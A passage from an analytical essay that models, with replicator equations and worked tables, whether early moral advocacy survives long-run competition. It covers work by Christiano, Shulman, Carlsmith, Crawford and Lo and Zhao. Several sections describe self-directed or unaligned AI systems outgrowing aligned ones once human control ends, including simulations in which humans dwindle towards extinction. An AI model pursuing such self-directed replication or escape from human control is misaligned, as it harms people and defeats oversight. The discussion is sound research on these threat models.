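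The model treats adoption as independent of how many people already hold the value, but people often pick up moral views from those who hold them. If each holder wins converts at a net rate of *c* a year while the value is rare, the extra term is *c* *x* (1 − *x*). This has the same form as the selection term, so the effective fitness cost becomes *s* − *c*. A view that slows its holders' growth by 1 per cent a year but wins converts at 1.2 per cent a year would spread for as long as it remained that persuasive.

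An early advantage can disappear even without competition. If *s* is zero and the other two rates are unchanged, the share settles at *u* / (*u* + *v*), or about 9 per cent, with a time constant of about 900 years. A share that starts at 90 per cent falls to 36 per cent after 1,000 years and to about 9.4 per cent after 5,000. The decline happens only because people gradually change their minds for reasons unrelated to what their ancestors believed. An argument for early advocacy therefore has to show both that competition will be weak and that values will be stable.

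The table uses the same rates to compare different degrees of lock-in, starting from a 10 per cent share.

| Case | Growth gap *s* | Abandonment *v* and adoption *u* | Where the share ends up | What doubling the starting odds achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard freezing: no abandonment and protected shares | No effect on shares | Zero | 10%, permanently | 18% instead of 10%, permanently |
| Frozen agents, still selected among | 1% | Zero | Towards zero; odds of one in a million after 1,160 years | A delay of 69 years |
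| Abandonment without selection | Zero | 0.1% and 0.01% | About 9% | A lead that fades over about 900 years |
| Abandonment and selection together | 1% | 0.1% and 0.01% | About 0.9% | A lead that fades over about 90 years |

Hard freezing therefore requires that agents' values never change and that the less competitive agents don't lose resources to the rest. The second requirement takes an enforcer, an agreement, or conditions in which nobody can take or outgrow what others hold.

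### Exact copies still compete

The equations imply that AI systems' values would not be locked in just because the systems could copy them perfectly, and the Price equation shows why. It splits the change in the average of any trait into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect transmission. If the trait is holding the advocated value, the selection part is −*s* *x* (1 − *x*), and the transmission part is −*v* *x* + *u* (1 − *x*). Exact copying makes the transmission part zero but does not change the selection part.

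*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors. Humans decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive, and that allocation is the system's fitness. Since a successor may be nothing like its parent, the model replaces small random mutations with an endlessly branching tree of possible programs. Harris proves that average fitness need not rise in this model and can even fall towards zero, because a successful system may design bad successors.

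Adding exact copies changes this. Harris assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some fixed chance η of producing a "locked" copy, which will only ever make more copies of itself. Suppose the best attainable fitness is a doubling each generation and η is 10 per cent. Unlocked programs lose at least a tenth of their offspring to the locked population, so their own numbers grow by a factor of at most 1.8 per generation. Locked copies of a program with a fitness of 1.95 grow by a factor of 1.95, so they outgrow all unlocked programs and all less fit locked ones. The same reasoning works for any fitness close to 2, so nearly the whole population ends up locked and close to the maximum.

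In Harris's model, faithful copying makes selection reliable. If every agent preserves its values forever, inheritance is perfect, which was the weakest premise when the agents were firms and states. The result requires an upper limit on fitness, because without one a large fraction of low-fitness programs can keep reappearing.

Harris also describes an effect that geneticists call the survival of the flattest. When mutation is frequent, a type whose mutants are nearly as fit as it is can outcompete a slightly fitter type whose mutants mostly do badly. He reports that experiments on viruses have confirmed this. Something similar can happen with values that differ in how well they last. Suppose holders of the advocated value grow 0.5 percentage points a year more slowly than everyone else, none of them ever give it up, and 1 per cent of non-holders adopt it each year. In the equation, its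 share then rises to 100 per cent. A value that is unusually easy to pass on intact can win despite somewhat lower fitness, provided its rivals are less durable.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models "aligned" AI systems, which use some of their resources to help humans, and "self-directed" ones, which put everything into replicating. At first humans control which systems run and can favour the aligned ones, but later that control ends. In the model, the earlier control affects the proportions of the two types when the period without control begins, but not which type selection favours afterwards.

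Selection after control may still favour some alignment. Systems that share a design can fail together, and if humans mostly restore the ones that helped them, helping is a kind of insurance. If humans restore all systems alike, helping only slows replication. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, aligned behaviour reduces replication by 5 per cent per AI generation, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. Within that time, the fully aligned type falls to about 8 per cent of its former abundance relative to its self-directed rival. If a human generation is 25 years, two AI generations pass each year and the fitness disadvantage is about 10 per cent a year, the highest in the first table.

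Change can also be much slower. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which selection favoured some alignment in the long run, but less than humans had instilled. The average share of aligned behaviour stayed at 0.87 or higher throughout the first human generation after control ended, so someone who checked at the end of that generation might conclude that the original values had lasted. But the long-run share was between 0.20 and 0.48, and the median time to get close to it ranged from 12 to 45 human generations, or roughly 300 to 1,100 years.

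In their model, the start has one lasting effect, which arises because selection can only favour a type that exists. If no fully self-directed systems remain when the period of control ends, and selection favours as little alignment as possible, the population settles on the least aligned type still present and stays there until a less aligned variant appears. Early advocates could in principle have a lasting effect by eliminating a rival value completely, but a single surviving holder or one later reinvention would be enough to undo it.

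AI might also lower the rates at which people abandon and adopt values (*v* and *u*). In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model how norms develop in a population that uses AI often, and warn of value lock-in when the AI's alignment does not adapt as people's values change. Such AI would reduce both rates, but it would preserve an early advantage only if it also affected the growth gap.

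### When a value does better by being common

The models so far hold *s* constant whether the advocated value is rare or dominant. In many competitions, though, a strategy's success depends on how many others use it. A company that refuses to buy from factory farms may struggle when its suppliers and customers don't care about the policy, and prosper when most of them insist on it. Game theorists call a competition like this, where each strategy does best among others who use it, a coordination game.

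Suppose the growth rate of a value's holders is proportional to the share of people who hold it, reaching 2 per cent a year if everyone does. If 45 per cent hold the advocated value, they grow by 0.9 per cent and holders of the rival value by 1.1 per cent. At 55 per cent the figures are reversed. At 50 per cent the two groups grow equally fast, but any small lead for either group widens.

| Starting share | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 300 years | After 390 years |
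|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 37% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 55% | 63% | 80% | 95% | 99% |

A campaign that moved the advocated value's share from 45 to 55 per cent would reverse the outcome, and the effect would last. The winning value is the fitter one at every moment after the start, but the starting share determines which value is fitter, so selection itself produces soft path dependence. In this case, early advocacy can have a lasting effect despite competition, but only if it carries the share across the threshold. Moving the share from 10 to 20 per cent would only delay the advocated value's disappearance.

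The threshold need not be one half. *Spatial effect on stochastic dynamics of bistable evolutionary games* (2014) gives a general formula. Let *a* be the payoff to a holder of the advocated value who meets another holder, and *b* the payoff to a holder who meets a rival. Let *c* be the payoff to a rival who meets a holder, and *d* the payoff to a rival who meets another rival. If *a* > *c* and *d* > *b*, the threshold share is (*d* − *b*) / (*a* − *c* + *d* − *b*). The larger *a* is, the smaller the starting share that holders need. With payoffs *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 1 and *d* = 1, the threshold is 25 per cent.

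The threshold can move or disappear when people change their minds. In the 50 per cent example, it rises to just over 55 per cent if we apply the earlier rates, with 0.1 per cent of holders abandoning the value each year and 0.01 per cent of others adopting it. The campaign that reached 55 per cent now fails, although the share stays near that level for several centuries before it collapses. If both rates were tripled, the advocated value would have no stable majority, and every starting point would lead to a share of about 1.3 per cent. *Spatial effect* similarly assumes mutation rates small enough to leave both outcomes stable. Lasting influence in a coordination game therefore requires fairly stable values as well as a good start.

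Lo and Zhao's model contains a threshold of this kind between populations. When AI systems can partly repair themselves, a larger human population gives them more reason to be helpful, and helpful AI makes the human population grow. Decline reinforces itself in the same way. Near such a threshold, early luck can matter as much as anyone's plans. Lo and Zhao simulated two histories with the same starting conditions but different random failures. In one, five failures held back the AI population during the first human generation. Human numbers grew enough to make it worthwhile for AI systems to be helpful, and both populations flourished. In the other, there was only one failure, the AI population grew faster, and humans dwindled towards extinction. Humans came out ahead within ten generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 simulated histories from the same start.

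Enforcement can create thresholds too. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) models an economy of AI agents with written constitutions and examines which principles would keep them taking care of humans even if selection could change their preferences. It looks for populations that return to their original state after small disturbances. It compares the problem to human societies where some people keep others generous by punishing selfishness, even at a loss to themselves. Punishers lose a lot when most people are selfish and little when hardly anyone is, so a generous norm that is already common can survive in conditions where it could not have started.

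Beliefs can also become stuck without one group outgrowing another. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models people and AI systems that learn from each other and defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. The threshold is (*N* − 1) λ₁ λ₂ = 1, where *N* is the number of agents and λ₁ and λ₂ measure how much people and AI trust each other. In simulations, groups converged on the truth when the left side was 0.9, but all 15 runs converged on something false when it was 1.1. With 101 agents, λ₁ λ₂ crosses the threshold at 0.01. The model is about factual estimates, so applying it to moral views is an extrapolation. If it does carry over, mutual reinforcement could bring the abandonment rate close to zero without anyone planning it.

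A value can also do better when it is rare. In the Hawk–Dove game, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia article, two animals contest a resource worth *V*, and the loser of a fight suffers harm *C*, which is greater than *V*. Aggressive hawks do well among peaceful doves and badly among other hawks, so the population moves towards a fraction *V*/*C* of hawks from any mixed start. If *C* is four times *V*, the population ends up three-quarters doves. Early advocacy for peacefulness would have no lasting effect here, but peacefulness would survive anyway, so the fading of an early advantage does not by itself show that anything valuable is lost.

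### Noise, small numbers and crowding

These equations all assume steady growth rates, but real ones fluctuate. Lo and Zhao prove that the logarithm of the ratio between two types drifts in proportion to the number of generations, while random fluctuations grow only with the square root of that number. The fitter type therefore eventually dominates, but its advantage may take a long time to show. Suppose the growth gap between two values varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the average gap is 1 per cent, the trend matches the typical size of the noise after 25 years. If it is 0.1 per cent, that takes 2,500 years, and until then the less fit value may well be ahead.

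Chance matters more when there are few competitors. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) points out that the replicator equation is exact only for an infinite population. A common rule in population genetics is that chance outweighs selection when the fitness disadvantage per generation is smaller than one divided by the size of the population. With a million competing agents, even tiny disadvantages would matter, but with a handful of states or AI developers, one war or one bad investment could decide which values survive. The result would then be unpredictable, and early advocates would not have much influence on it unless they could affect those few actors directly.

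The standard equations also assume that agents meet at random, in proportion to their numbers. If holders of a value trade mainly with one another, they can be a majority in their own circle but a minority overall. In the coordination example, a community where 80 per cent share the value could grow even if only 20 per cent of the whole world held it. The size of the population an advocate needs to persuade therefore depends on who deals with whom.

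The simple model's largest omission is crowding. It lets both groups grow without limit, which is impossible in a finite universe. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) show in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* that the replicator equation can give wrong predictions when the population is bounded and types differ in how fast they would grow on their own. Even when the equation predicts that one type must win, both types can survive or the other type can win.

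The outcome then depends on how closely the two groups compete for the same things. Suppose that in an empty world holders of the advocated value would grow by 2 per cent a year and their rivals by 3 per cent. If each group crowds the other as much as it crowds itself, the odds shrink by 1 per cent a year, as before, and the advocated value disappears. If each crowds the other only half as much, perhaps because they live in different places or use different resources, the advocated value settles at 20 per cent of the total from any starting point above zero.

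## The argument that competition need not favour any particular values

All these models take the fitness cost *s* as given, and selection makes an advocated value fade only while *s* is above zero. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Carl Shulman have argued that for many values it could be close to zero. Anyone who cares about the distant future, whatever their values, has reason to survive, gather resources and hold off rivals in the meantime. Someone who wants to fill the galaxy with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with statues would therefore do much the same things until they controlled it. Neither would outgrow the other, so their shares would stay the same.

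### Selection for patience

Christiano made this case in his 2013 post *Why might the future be good?* He was answering people who expect the world to slide into cut-throat competition and lose its empathy unless someone makes an extraordinary effort to prevent it. In his example, one agent wants a universe full of happy people and its rival wants a universe full of copies of itself. To keep the rival from expanding unchecked, the altruist would gather resources just as hard or join with others to stop it, and would spend its share on happiness later.

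Competition seems to have favoured particular values in the past, but Christiano gave two reasons why that history could mislead. First, animals, and to a large extent humans, follow drives rather than plan backwards from distant goals, so evolution could make them expand only by making them want food, mates and territory. Similarly, organisations that value growth for its own sake grow easily, while those that want it for some other purpose struggle to grow without compromising that purpose. Second, people pass on their values badly. Children differ from their parents, and a foundation can expand only by hiring staff, who slowly pull it back towards the opinions of the general population. AI could remove both obstacles if people learned to build systems that plan over very long periods and copy their values exactly.

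Christiano concluded that "what natural selection selects for is patience". Suppose three funds start at the same size and each earn 5 per cent a year. One spends 3 per cent of its wealth each year on its owner's pleasures, and another spends 3 per cent on animal shelters. The third reinvests everything because its owner wants to build an enormous monument in the distant future. After 100 years the monument fund has about 18 times as much money as either of the others, because spending on animals slowed growth just as much as spending on pleasure. The animal lover could have kept pace by reinvesting everything and opening the shelters later, but the animals alive in the meantime would have got nothing.

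Patient people are not necessarily kind, so Christiano's argument also needed the claim that people's long-term preferences are fairly good. He guessed that a future shaped by a mixture of humanity's long-term interests would be perhaps 10 times worse than one shaped by his own values, and probably not 1,000 times worse. He also suspected that altruists with only 1 per cent of the resources would create most of the value, because self-interested people have little reason to bring many happy people into existence. These are personal judgements, and he said his impressions came mostly from academics and intellectuals.

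Christiano expected altruism to gain influence anyway, so he cared more about preventing disruptions than about changing what people value, though he still thought it worthwhile to spread altruism faster. Someone who accepts only the weaker claim, that competition does not favour some patient agents over others, has more reason for early advocacy than he did, because if *s* is zero and nobody's values drift, whatever an advocate adds to the starting share is permanent.

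The argument depends on reaching that stable condition with decent values intact. A commenter objected that AI systems designed to keep their values stable might be less efficient than other designs, and might therefore survive only if they had no competitors. Christiano accepted that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that people would handle this problem above 50 per cent but below 90.

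### Eudaimonians and Locusts

An altruist that must keep up with every rival has to keep postponing the good it wants to do. If the competition never ended, the altruist would never do any good, and would behave just like an agent that wanted only growth. In his 2012 reply to Hanson's account of the cosmic commons, Shulman argues that a race to colonise space would end, so an altruist could wait until then to do good.

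Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with large numbers of people living rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible. He argued that the Eudaimonians could expand at nearly full speed until they got to the most distant galaxies they could reach, and only then start building the societies they wanted.

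Both civilisations would use self-replicating probes. Each probe would need an AI program, astronomical data and a huge library of technical knowledge, which Shulman thought might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The Eudaimonians' instructions for what to do after the race might add one part in a billion to that data. The probe's fuel, shielding and factory equipment could weigh far more than its memory, so he estimated the loss of speed at perhaps one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would travel 9,999,999,999.99, so at close to the speed of light they would arrive about four days later.

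Even a tiny penalty would eventually be decisive in an endless universe, because faster probes would get ahead of slower ones and surround them. But the universe is expanding, and more distant galaxies recede faster, so Shulman estimated that probes could reach only those within a few billion light years.

The slower civilisation's share depends heavily on the size of its speed penalty. Suppose the two civilisations launch together from points 10 light years apart, each star system goes to whoever arrives first, and the expansion of space only limits the range to 10 billion light years. The slower civilisation then gets everything within a sphere whose diameter is about 10 light years divided by the speed penalty.

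| Speed penalty | Diameter of the slower side's sphere (light years) | Slower side's share of everything in range |
|---|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 10 trillion | 49.96% |
| One in a billion | 10 billion | 12.5% |
| One in 100 million | 1 billion | 0.01% |
| 1 per cent | 1,000 | Almost nothing |

On Shulman's estimate, the Eudaimonians would keep nearly all of their half. If the penalty were a thousand times larger, they would keep an eighth of the total, and with a penalty of 1 per cent they would be confined to their own neighbourhood. A ten-year head start would cancel a penalty of one in a billion, but cancelling a penalty of 1 per cent would take a head start of about 100 million years.

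Shulman had a separate answer to the worry that Locusts would gain speed by burning up whole solar systems. The Eudaimonians would do the same for as long as it increased the total they could eventually turn into good lives. Early in the race, a little burning might win them many systems. Towards the end, few systems would be left to win, so they would have no reason to burn the last ones they reached. Because 27 per cent of a sphere's volume lies in the outermost tenth of its radius, they would still have over a quarter of their territory even if they burned everything before that. Their values would survive in part, and the loss would depend on how long burning remained worthwhile.

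Hanson agreed in a comment that patient colonists could do this, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming patience into a probe is easier than finding it in a human. Like Bostrom, he expected error-correcting codes to make copying nearly perfect.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano's later, more general version takes its name from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the player who goes second had a strategy that always won, the opponent could open with any move and then copy that strategy, and both players would win. Since that is impossible, the player who goes second has no such strategy. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies the idea to competition between people and unaligned AI systems, meaning systems whose goals conflict with human ones. It assumes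 that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", which they could later use for any purpose.

Christiano assumed this for the sake of argument. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai, a computer scientist, suggested treating it as a goal, since people would have to work to make it true. Dai also pointed out that an equal share of influence does not guarantee a good result, and that people might not be able to capture an equal share.

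Humans might lose some influence over the long run, partly because many people care mostly about the near future. Suppose humans and unaligned AI systems each control half of the world's resources, but humans devote only a fifth of theirs to the long run while the AI systems devote everything. Humans would then control a sixth of the resources aimed at the long run (10% of the world's total, against 50% for the AI systems). Christiano thought that AI systems might gain a one-time advantage of this kind, but that human influence would not keep shrinking afterwards. In the equations, the odds fall once and then *s* is zero, so human values survive in part. Dai replied that a single loss of this kind could still throw away much of the future's potential value.

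Dai also worried that an AI that defers to its user, mistakes included, will do worse than one that works out what the user really wants, and that hostile systems could exploit the difference. He added that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to let their own AI copy it. Christiano answered that he had in mind AI with a broad brief, such as gathering flexible influence while leaving its user in control. Such an AI would draw on everything its rivals knew to judge which resources mattered. He conceded that people might also fail by handing resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. That AI's values would then gain a larger share even though other people knew how to build AI that served them.

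### How good values could be at a disadvantage

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the assumption more sceptically in *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk. He asked whether some values would handicap their holders even if every group could build highly capable AI that did exactly what the group wanted. He set aside whether human labour can compete, and the extra resources needed to make an AI pursue good goals at all, which is a problem for technical alignment research.

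Carlsmith's main example is Locust-like values, which seek only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. A Locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster, which nobody who wanted to use the galaxy for something would want to do. Shulman's one-in-a-trillion penalty comes from carrying a few extra instructions, whereas Carlsmith's comes from reluctance to burn resources one wants to use. A persistent gap of 1 per cent would leave the Eudaimonians with almost nothing. They could close it by burning as much as the Locusts for most of the race, as Shulman proposed, so he and Carlsmith differ mainly over how much speed burning adds and for how long. Carlsmith said that he was no expert on the physics and was surprised by how confidently people reassured him about it.

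Moral constraints are a more familiar handicap. A rival may lie, cheat and steal when a good agent won't. This may or may not give the rival a net advantage, because people also prefer to deal with those they trust. But even a small net advantage would be decisive if the competition went on for long enough.

The most competitive strategy might create suffering, exploitation or tyranny. An altruist who copied it would destroy part of what they were competing to protect. Carlsmith noted that liberal societies have done well over roughly the last century, but he thought this was too little evidence to rule out a harsher system beating them.

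Agents with good values may also have to protect frail biological humans, and a rival with nobody to protect can threaten those humans or put the resources it saves into expansion. Another rival might save resources by not caring whether its successors share its values. Its goals might then drift, but that would not help an altruist it had already outgrown.

Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion, perhaps because they are simple or flattering. The equations represent this as a difference in the rate at which people change their minds, which could favour either side. Finally, a less reflective or less cautious agent might gain an advantage by acting while others are still thinking, even if it did something it would regret on reflection.

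A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Carlsmith posted the transcript, raised a further risk, vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would spread through space and destroy everything it reached. If a small group could trigger it, an altruist might hold most of the universe's resources and still lose everything unless someone policed those who held the rest. The commenter also worried that a race to launch probes would disadvantage those who wanted time to reflect or to set up safeguards against such dangers.

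Carlsmith's list shows that strategy-stealing cannot hold for every possible pair of rivals, but it is weaker evidence about the rivals that good agents will actually face. In the discussion after the talk, Carlsmith admitted that his method was slightly unfair, because he could search all possible value systems for one with an advantage. Many bad agents have scruples, dependants and irrational habits. A perfectly ruthless rival matters only if someone creates it or competition produces it from less extreme beginnings, and it obtains enough resources to start growing.

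### Harmful races and conflicts of value

Carlsmith thinks writers on this subject, including Scott Alexander in *Meditations on Moloch*, often fail to distinguish a race that harms everyone in it from a contest in which one side's values give it an advantage. Whether an agreement can help depends on which kind of competition it is.

Suppose two civilisations are competing for 100 galaxies to build in. If both race, each gets 50 but burns 30 to go faster, leaving 20. If both go slowly, each gets 50 and keeps them all. If only one races, it gets 90, burns 30 and has 60 left, while the slow one gets 10.

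| | The other goes slowly | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 50 usable galaxies | 10 usable galaxies |
| Race | 60 usable galaxies | 20 usable galaxies |

Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so without a binding agreement both race and end up with 20. Both would rather have 50, so they would welcome an agreement that neither could break. This is as true of a civilisation that wants to build paperclips as of one that wants to build happy societies. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help rivals make credible commitments and so avoid many races of this kind. Even if they fail, each side's values keep an equal share of whatever is left, so a value that advocates had promoted would lose only part of the share it would have had under an agreement.

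If one of the civilisations is instead the Locusts, whose aim is to burn galaxies as fast as possible, they gain nothing from an agreement to go slowly, because they want the burning that everyone else counts as waste. The Eudaimonians still do better by racing, since they end up with 20 usable galaxies instead of 10, but they can't get 50 by negotiating. The same problem arises in an arms race with Locusts that like building weapons. Carlsmith likens restraint towards such a rival to cooperating with a program that always betrays its partner, where the generosity is wasted because the program won't change its behaviour in return.

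Real rivals may care about more than growth. An agent that values growth for its own sake but also wants beautiful cities could accept a slower race in exchange for more of them. Carlsmith expects a spectrum of such agents, with competition tending to push them towards the Locust end. The less they care about anything besides growth, the less room there is for agreement.

When neither an agreement nor matching the Locusts' tactics is enough, the usual proposal is to stop them from arising or growing powerful. That might mean banning the creation of agents with such values, or limiting reproduction, space travel and military strength. Carlsmith finds this frightening, and compares it with the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. Like Bostrom, he worries that the power to impose such limits could produce a tyranny. But he thinks the best futures probably require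 a good deal of constraint, at least on Locust-like values. If he is right, persuading most people of a value won't be enough to protect it from Locusts, because a small unpersuaded group could still outgrow everyone else.

Losing to Locusts might not destroy everything of value. They would need advanced technology and high intelligence to colonise space, and Carlsmith leaves open whether any sufficiently intelligent agent that models itself must be conscious. If so, a universe dominated by Locusts would at least contain conscious minds. He is much less hopeful that competition would preserve pleasure or kindness to the weak.

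### Fanatics, egoists and the patient minority

Patient agents can be dangerous without being Locusts. In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk (a research group that works to prevent suffering on a vast scale), Neil Crawford (2024) used the replicator equation to challenge Christiano's argument. He divided people into longtermists, who care strongly about the future, and shorttermists, who don't. Aligned longtermists are the longtermists who roughly share Christiano's values. In his basic model, each person has equal influence and nobody can lock in values. A group's rate of propagation, which replaces fitness in the equation, includes the converts it wins.

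In the favourable case, 1 per cent of the population are aligned longtermists and the rest are shorttermists. If the aligned group, which holds the advocated value, always propagates faster, its share approaches 100 per cent. With a 50 per cent annual advantage, it reaches 10 per cent within 5 years and 60 per cent within 10. With a 10 per cent advantage, Crawford says it reaches 5 per cent within 7 years, but his equation gives about 17 years.

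Crawford then added fanatics, who also care about the long run but want something the aligned group would hate. His examples include religious extremists, Nazis and Maoists. The aligned group again starts at 1 per cent, with a propagation rate of 1.5. The fanatics start at 0.2 per cent with a rate of 1.8, and the shorttermists have a rate of 1. The aligned share climbs to just over 20 per cent after about 8 time steps, then falls back to close to 1 per cent by step 20, when the fanatics have almost everything else. An observer at step 8 would have seen the advocated value's share grow about twentyfold, and might reasonably have expected it to win.

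The result follows from the assumed rates, so it shows what could happen rather than what is likely. If fanatics and aligned longtermists both propagated at a rate of 1.5, they would stay at their starting ratio of one to five, and the aligned group would end up with about 83 per cent. Pure strategy-stealing would predict this, since both groups care about the future and differ only in what they want from it. To win, the fanatics need some advantage, such as a simpler message or a greater willingness to use violence. Crawford suggests that fear and uncertainty help fanatical movements recruit, while the aligned group may reason better and cooperate more. He admits it is implausible that one fanatical group would always have a higher rate.

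A later example shows why temporary surges matter less than averages. Ten fanatical groups each start with 9.5 per cent of the population, and aligned longtermists make up the other 5 per cent. At each step, one fanatical group grows at a rate of 2 and the other nine at 0.8, with the groups taking turns at the higher rate. The aligned longtermists grow at a constant rate of 1.5. Some rival is always growing faster, but the longtermists eventually outnumber them all because each fanatical group averages only 0.92.

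Crawford also doubts that caring about the future brings influence over it. Longtermists know that their actions could have enormous unintended effects and that their moral views may be mistaken, so they may hesitate to do anything drastic. People with short-term aims can rebuild institutions for their own benefit without worrying about the consequences a century later. He concludes that nobody has a principled way to assign probabilities to these growth rates, so nobody should be confident the future will be good.

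In *The Future of Darwinism* (2013), the essayist Brian Tomasik reached a similar view. He doubted that altruists would have an advantage over egoists, though he found it plausible that some pure altruism would survive, since strategic altruists could fight for power as hard as anyone else. Corporations, governments and rich individuals are strategic too, and he could not see how thinking about events a million years away would help anyone displace them. Even if early influence over AGI were the decisive advantage, wealthy egoists would invest in AGI companies as well. An egoist who expected to live for billions of years would have as much reason to be patient as an altruist.

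Tomasik's best guess is that altruists will remain a minority, at roughly their present share of powerful people. He expects one thing that people call altruism, cooperation between powerful agents, to persist because it benefits both sides. Another, concern for animals or for simple digital minds that might suffer, doesn't benefit those who hold it in this way, and he thinks much of it comes from emotions that could disappear under competition. Advocates of a wider moral circle might therefore keep only part of what they fought for, even if cooperation remained common.

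He adds that values drift for reasons unrelated to selection. He thinks selection on human values is currently weak, except in cases like the Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade procreation. Yet human values have changed a great deal, and he expects any altruists in the year 2500 to want very different things from altruists alive now. Strategy-stealing does not prevent this, because it concerns how much influence people's successors will have, not whether those successors will agree with them.

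### Values that can wait and values that cannot

How well a value survives competition therefore depends largely on when its holders have to spend resources on it. Someone who wants to create happy lives can postpone all of that spending until the competition is over, but someone who refuses to use suffering workers bears extra expense during the competition whenever such workers would be cheaper.

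Costs paid during competition also differ in how they grow. Suppose a civilisation has 100 units of wealth, which grows by 5 per cent a year before moral spending. If looking after the people and animals on Earth costs a fixed 1 unit a year, its wealth relative to an otherwise identical rival without such dependants falls to about 80 per cent over the first century or so and then stays there. If it instead spends 1 per cent of its wealth each year on moral aims, its relative wealth falls to 37 per cent after 100 years and to less than 1 per cent after 500. A civilisation can therefore survive a modest fixed obligation, but not one that grows with the economy, however small the percentage. Protecting dependants from attack may be a growing cost, because stronger attackers could make defence more expensive.

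| Moral aim | When its holders pay | What happens if competition lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Fill their own share of space with good lives | After the race | Kept in full, in proportion to the starting share |
| Look after the people and animals on Earth | Throughout, at a roughly fixed cost | Kept in part, with a permanently smaller share |
| Never lie or steal | Throughout, at a cost that grows with the economy | Lost, unless trust brings in more than dishonesty would |
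| Never create workers who suffer | Throughout, at a cost that grows with the economy | Lost, if suffering workers are cheaper |
| Prevent cruelty everywhere | Throughout, against the resistance of others | Limited to their own territory, unless others agree or accept payment |

The last row matters for much of today's advocacy. Someone who wants to add happy lives to the universe gets half of what they want from half of its resources, but someone who mainly wants to stop factory farming or the creation of suffering digital minds may get very little from half if the owners of the other half continue these practices. Strategy-stealing would preserve the advocate's bargaining power, but the animals or digital minds would benefit only if the advocate could use that power to change what others did.

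Postponing moral spending could itself change a civilisation's values. Carlsmith lists, among the difficulties of restraining competition, people's tendency to start wanting for its own sake what they first wanted as a means. An altruistic civilisation that spent a million years gathering resources might come to care mainly about gathering resources. Any branch that did so would keep growing when the others stopped to build good societies, and selection would then begin to act on the difference. The branches that stopped would keep their territory only if holding it took far fewer resources than seizing it.

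## Estimates of how likely unchecked competition is

Assadi thinks three conditions could stop competition from steering the future: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or defence that is easier than attack. He combines them into a rough method for judging how likely an evolutionary future is. The method relies on personal judgements, since nobody can measure the chance of a world government in the year 3000, but it shows what someone must believe to dismiss the possibility of such a future.

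### Three ways to stop competition

A world government, in Assadi's sense, has a monopoly on legitimate force wherever humans or their successors live, including in space. It could ban practices that nobody wants but that give their users an advantage, much as Bostrom argued a singleton could. One might form voluntarily, if bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency gained the power to impose their decisions by force, or through conquest, after one country grew much faster than the rest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take the United States or China from 15 per cent to, say, 95. But if the country's output grew relative to everyone else's by the same factor as Britain's did, its share would reach only about 75 per cent. Wealth may not be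 enough for conquest anyway, since North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output and deters invasion with nuclear weapons and artillery.

Coordination can work without a government. Assadi borrows the economist Elinor Ostrom's example of fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who prevented overfishing in the 1970s. They limited licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved one spot along each day. Anyone who cheated was in somebody else's spot, so the fishers could enforce the rules themselves.

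Rival states find this harder because they can't easily commit themselves to an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory 60 to 40 instead of fighting, but the stronger country might make new demands once it held its 60 per cent. Assadi discusses possible remedies, including large deposits that a country forfeits if it breaks a treaty, and "treaty bots", robots that rivals build together to enforce an agreement.

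Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve the problem by showing each other their code and rewriting themselves so that they cannot break a promise. Assadi isn't convinced, because if future systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be about as opaque to them as human brains are to people. He also cites the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write code that looks harmless to expert readers but secretly misbehaves. The 2015 task was to write software for checking that a country was dismantling nuclear warheads. The winning program could mistake an object with very little fissile material for a warhead, which would have let the country keep more weapons than it had promised. A stricter programming language might have prevented that trick, but two governments could still misunderstand what their shared program would do.

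Prosperity might help, because people who already have plenty gain less from taking more and have more to lose by fighting. But Assadi points out that this depends on a quirk of human psychology that could change. Competition might favour agents who never feel they have enough.

The last condition, a strong defensive advantage, removes the need for agreement. If nobody can take what others hold, each group can live as it likes, as foragers on remote islands did before farmers could reach them. But a group might have to compete hard until it reached that safety, so its members would need to give up present consumption for benefits far in the future. Assadi does not know whether they would.

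### The lower bound and its missing factor

If competition is certain to produce an evolutionary future whenever all three conditions are absent, the chance of such a future is at least the chance that all three are absent:

*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination, given no world government) × *P*(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

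Assadi does not put numbers into the formula. With illustrative values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the bound is 18 per cent. With 0.2 for each factor it is 0.8 per cent, but those values take a good deal of confidence, because they imply that a world government is 80 per cent likely, that coordination would still be 80 per cent likely without one, and that defence would be 80 per cent likely to save the situation if both failed.

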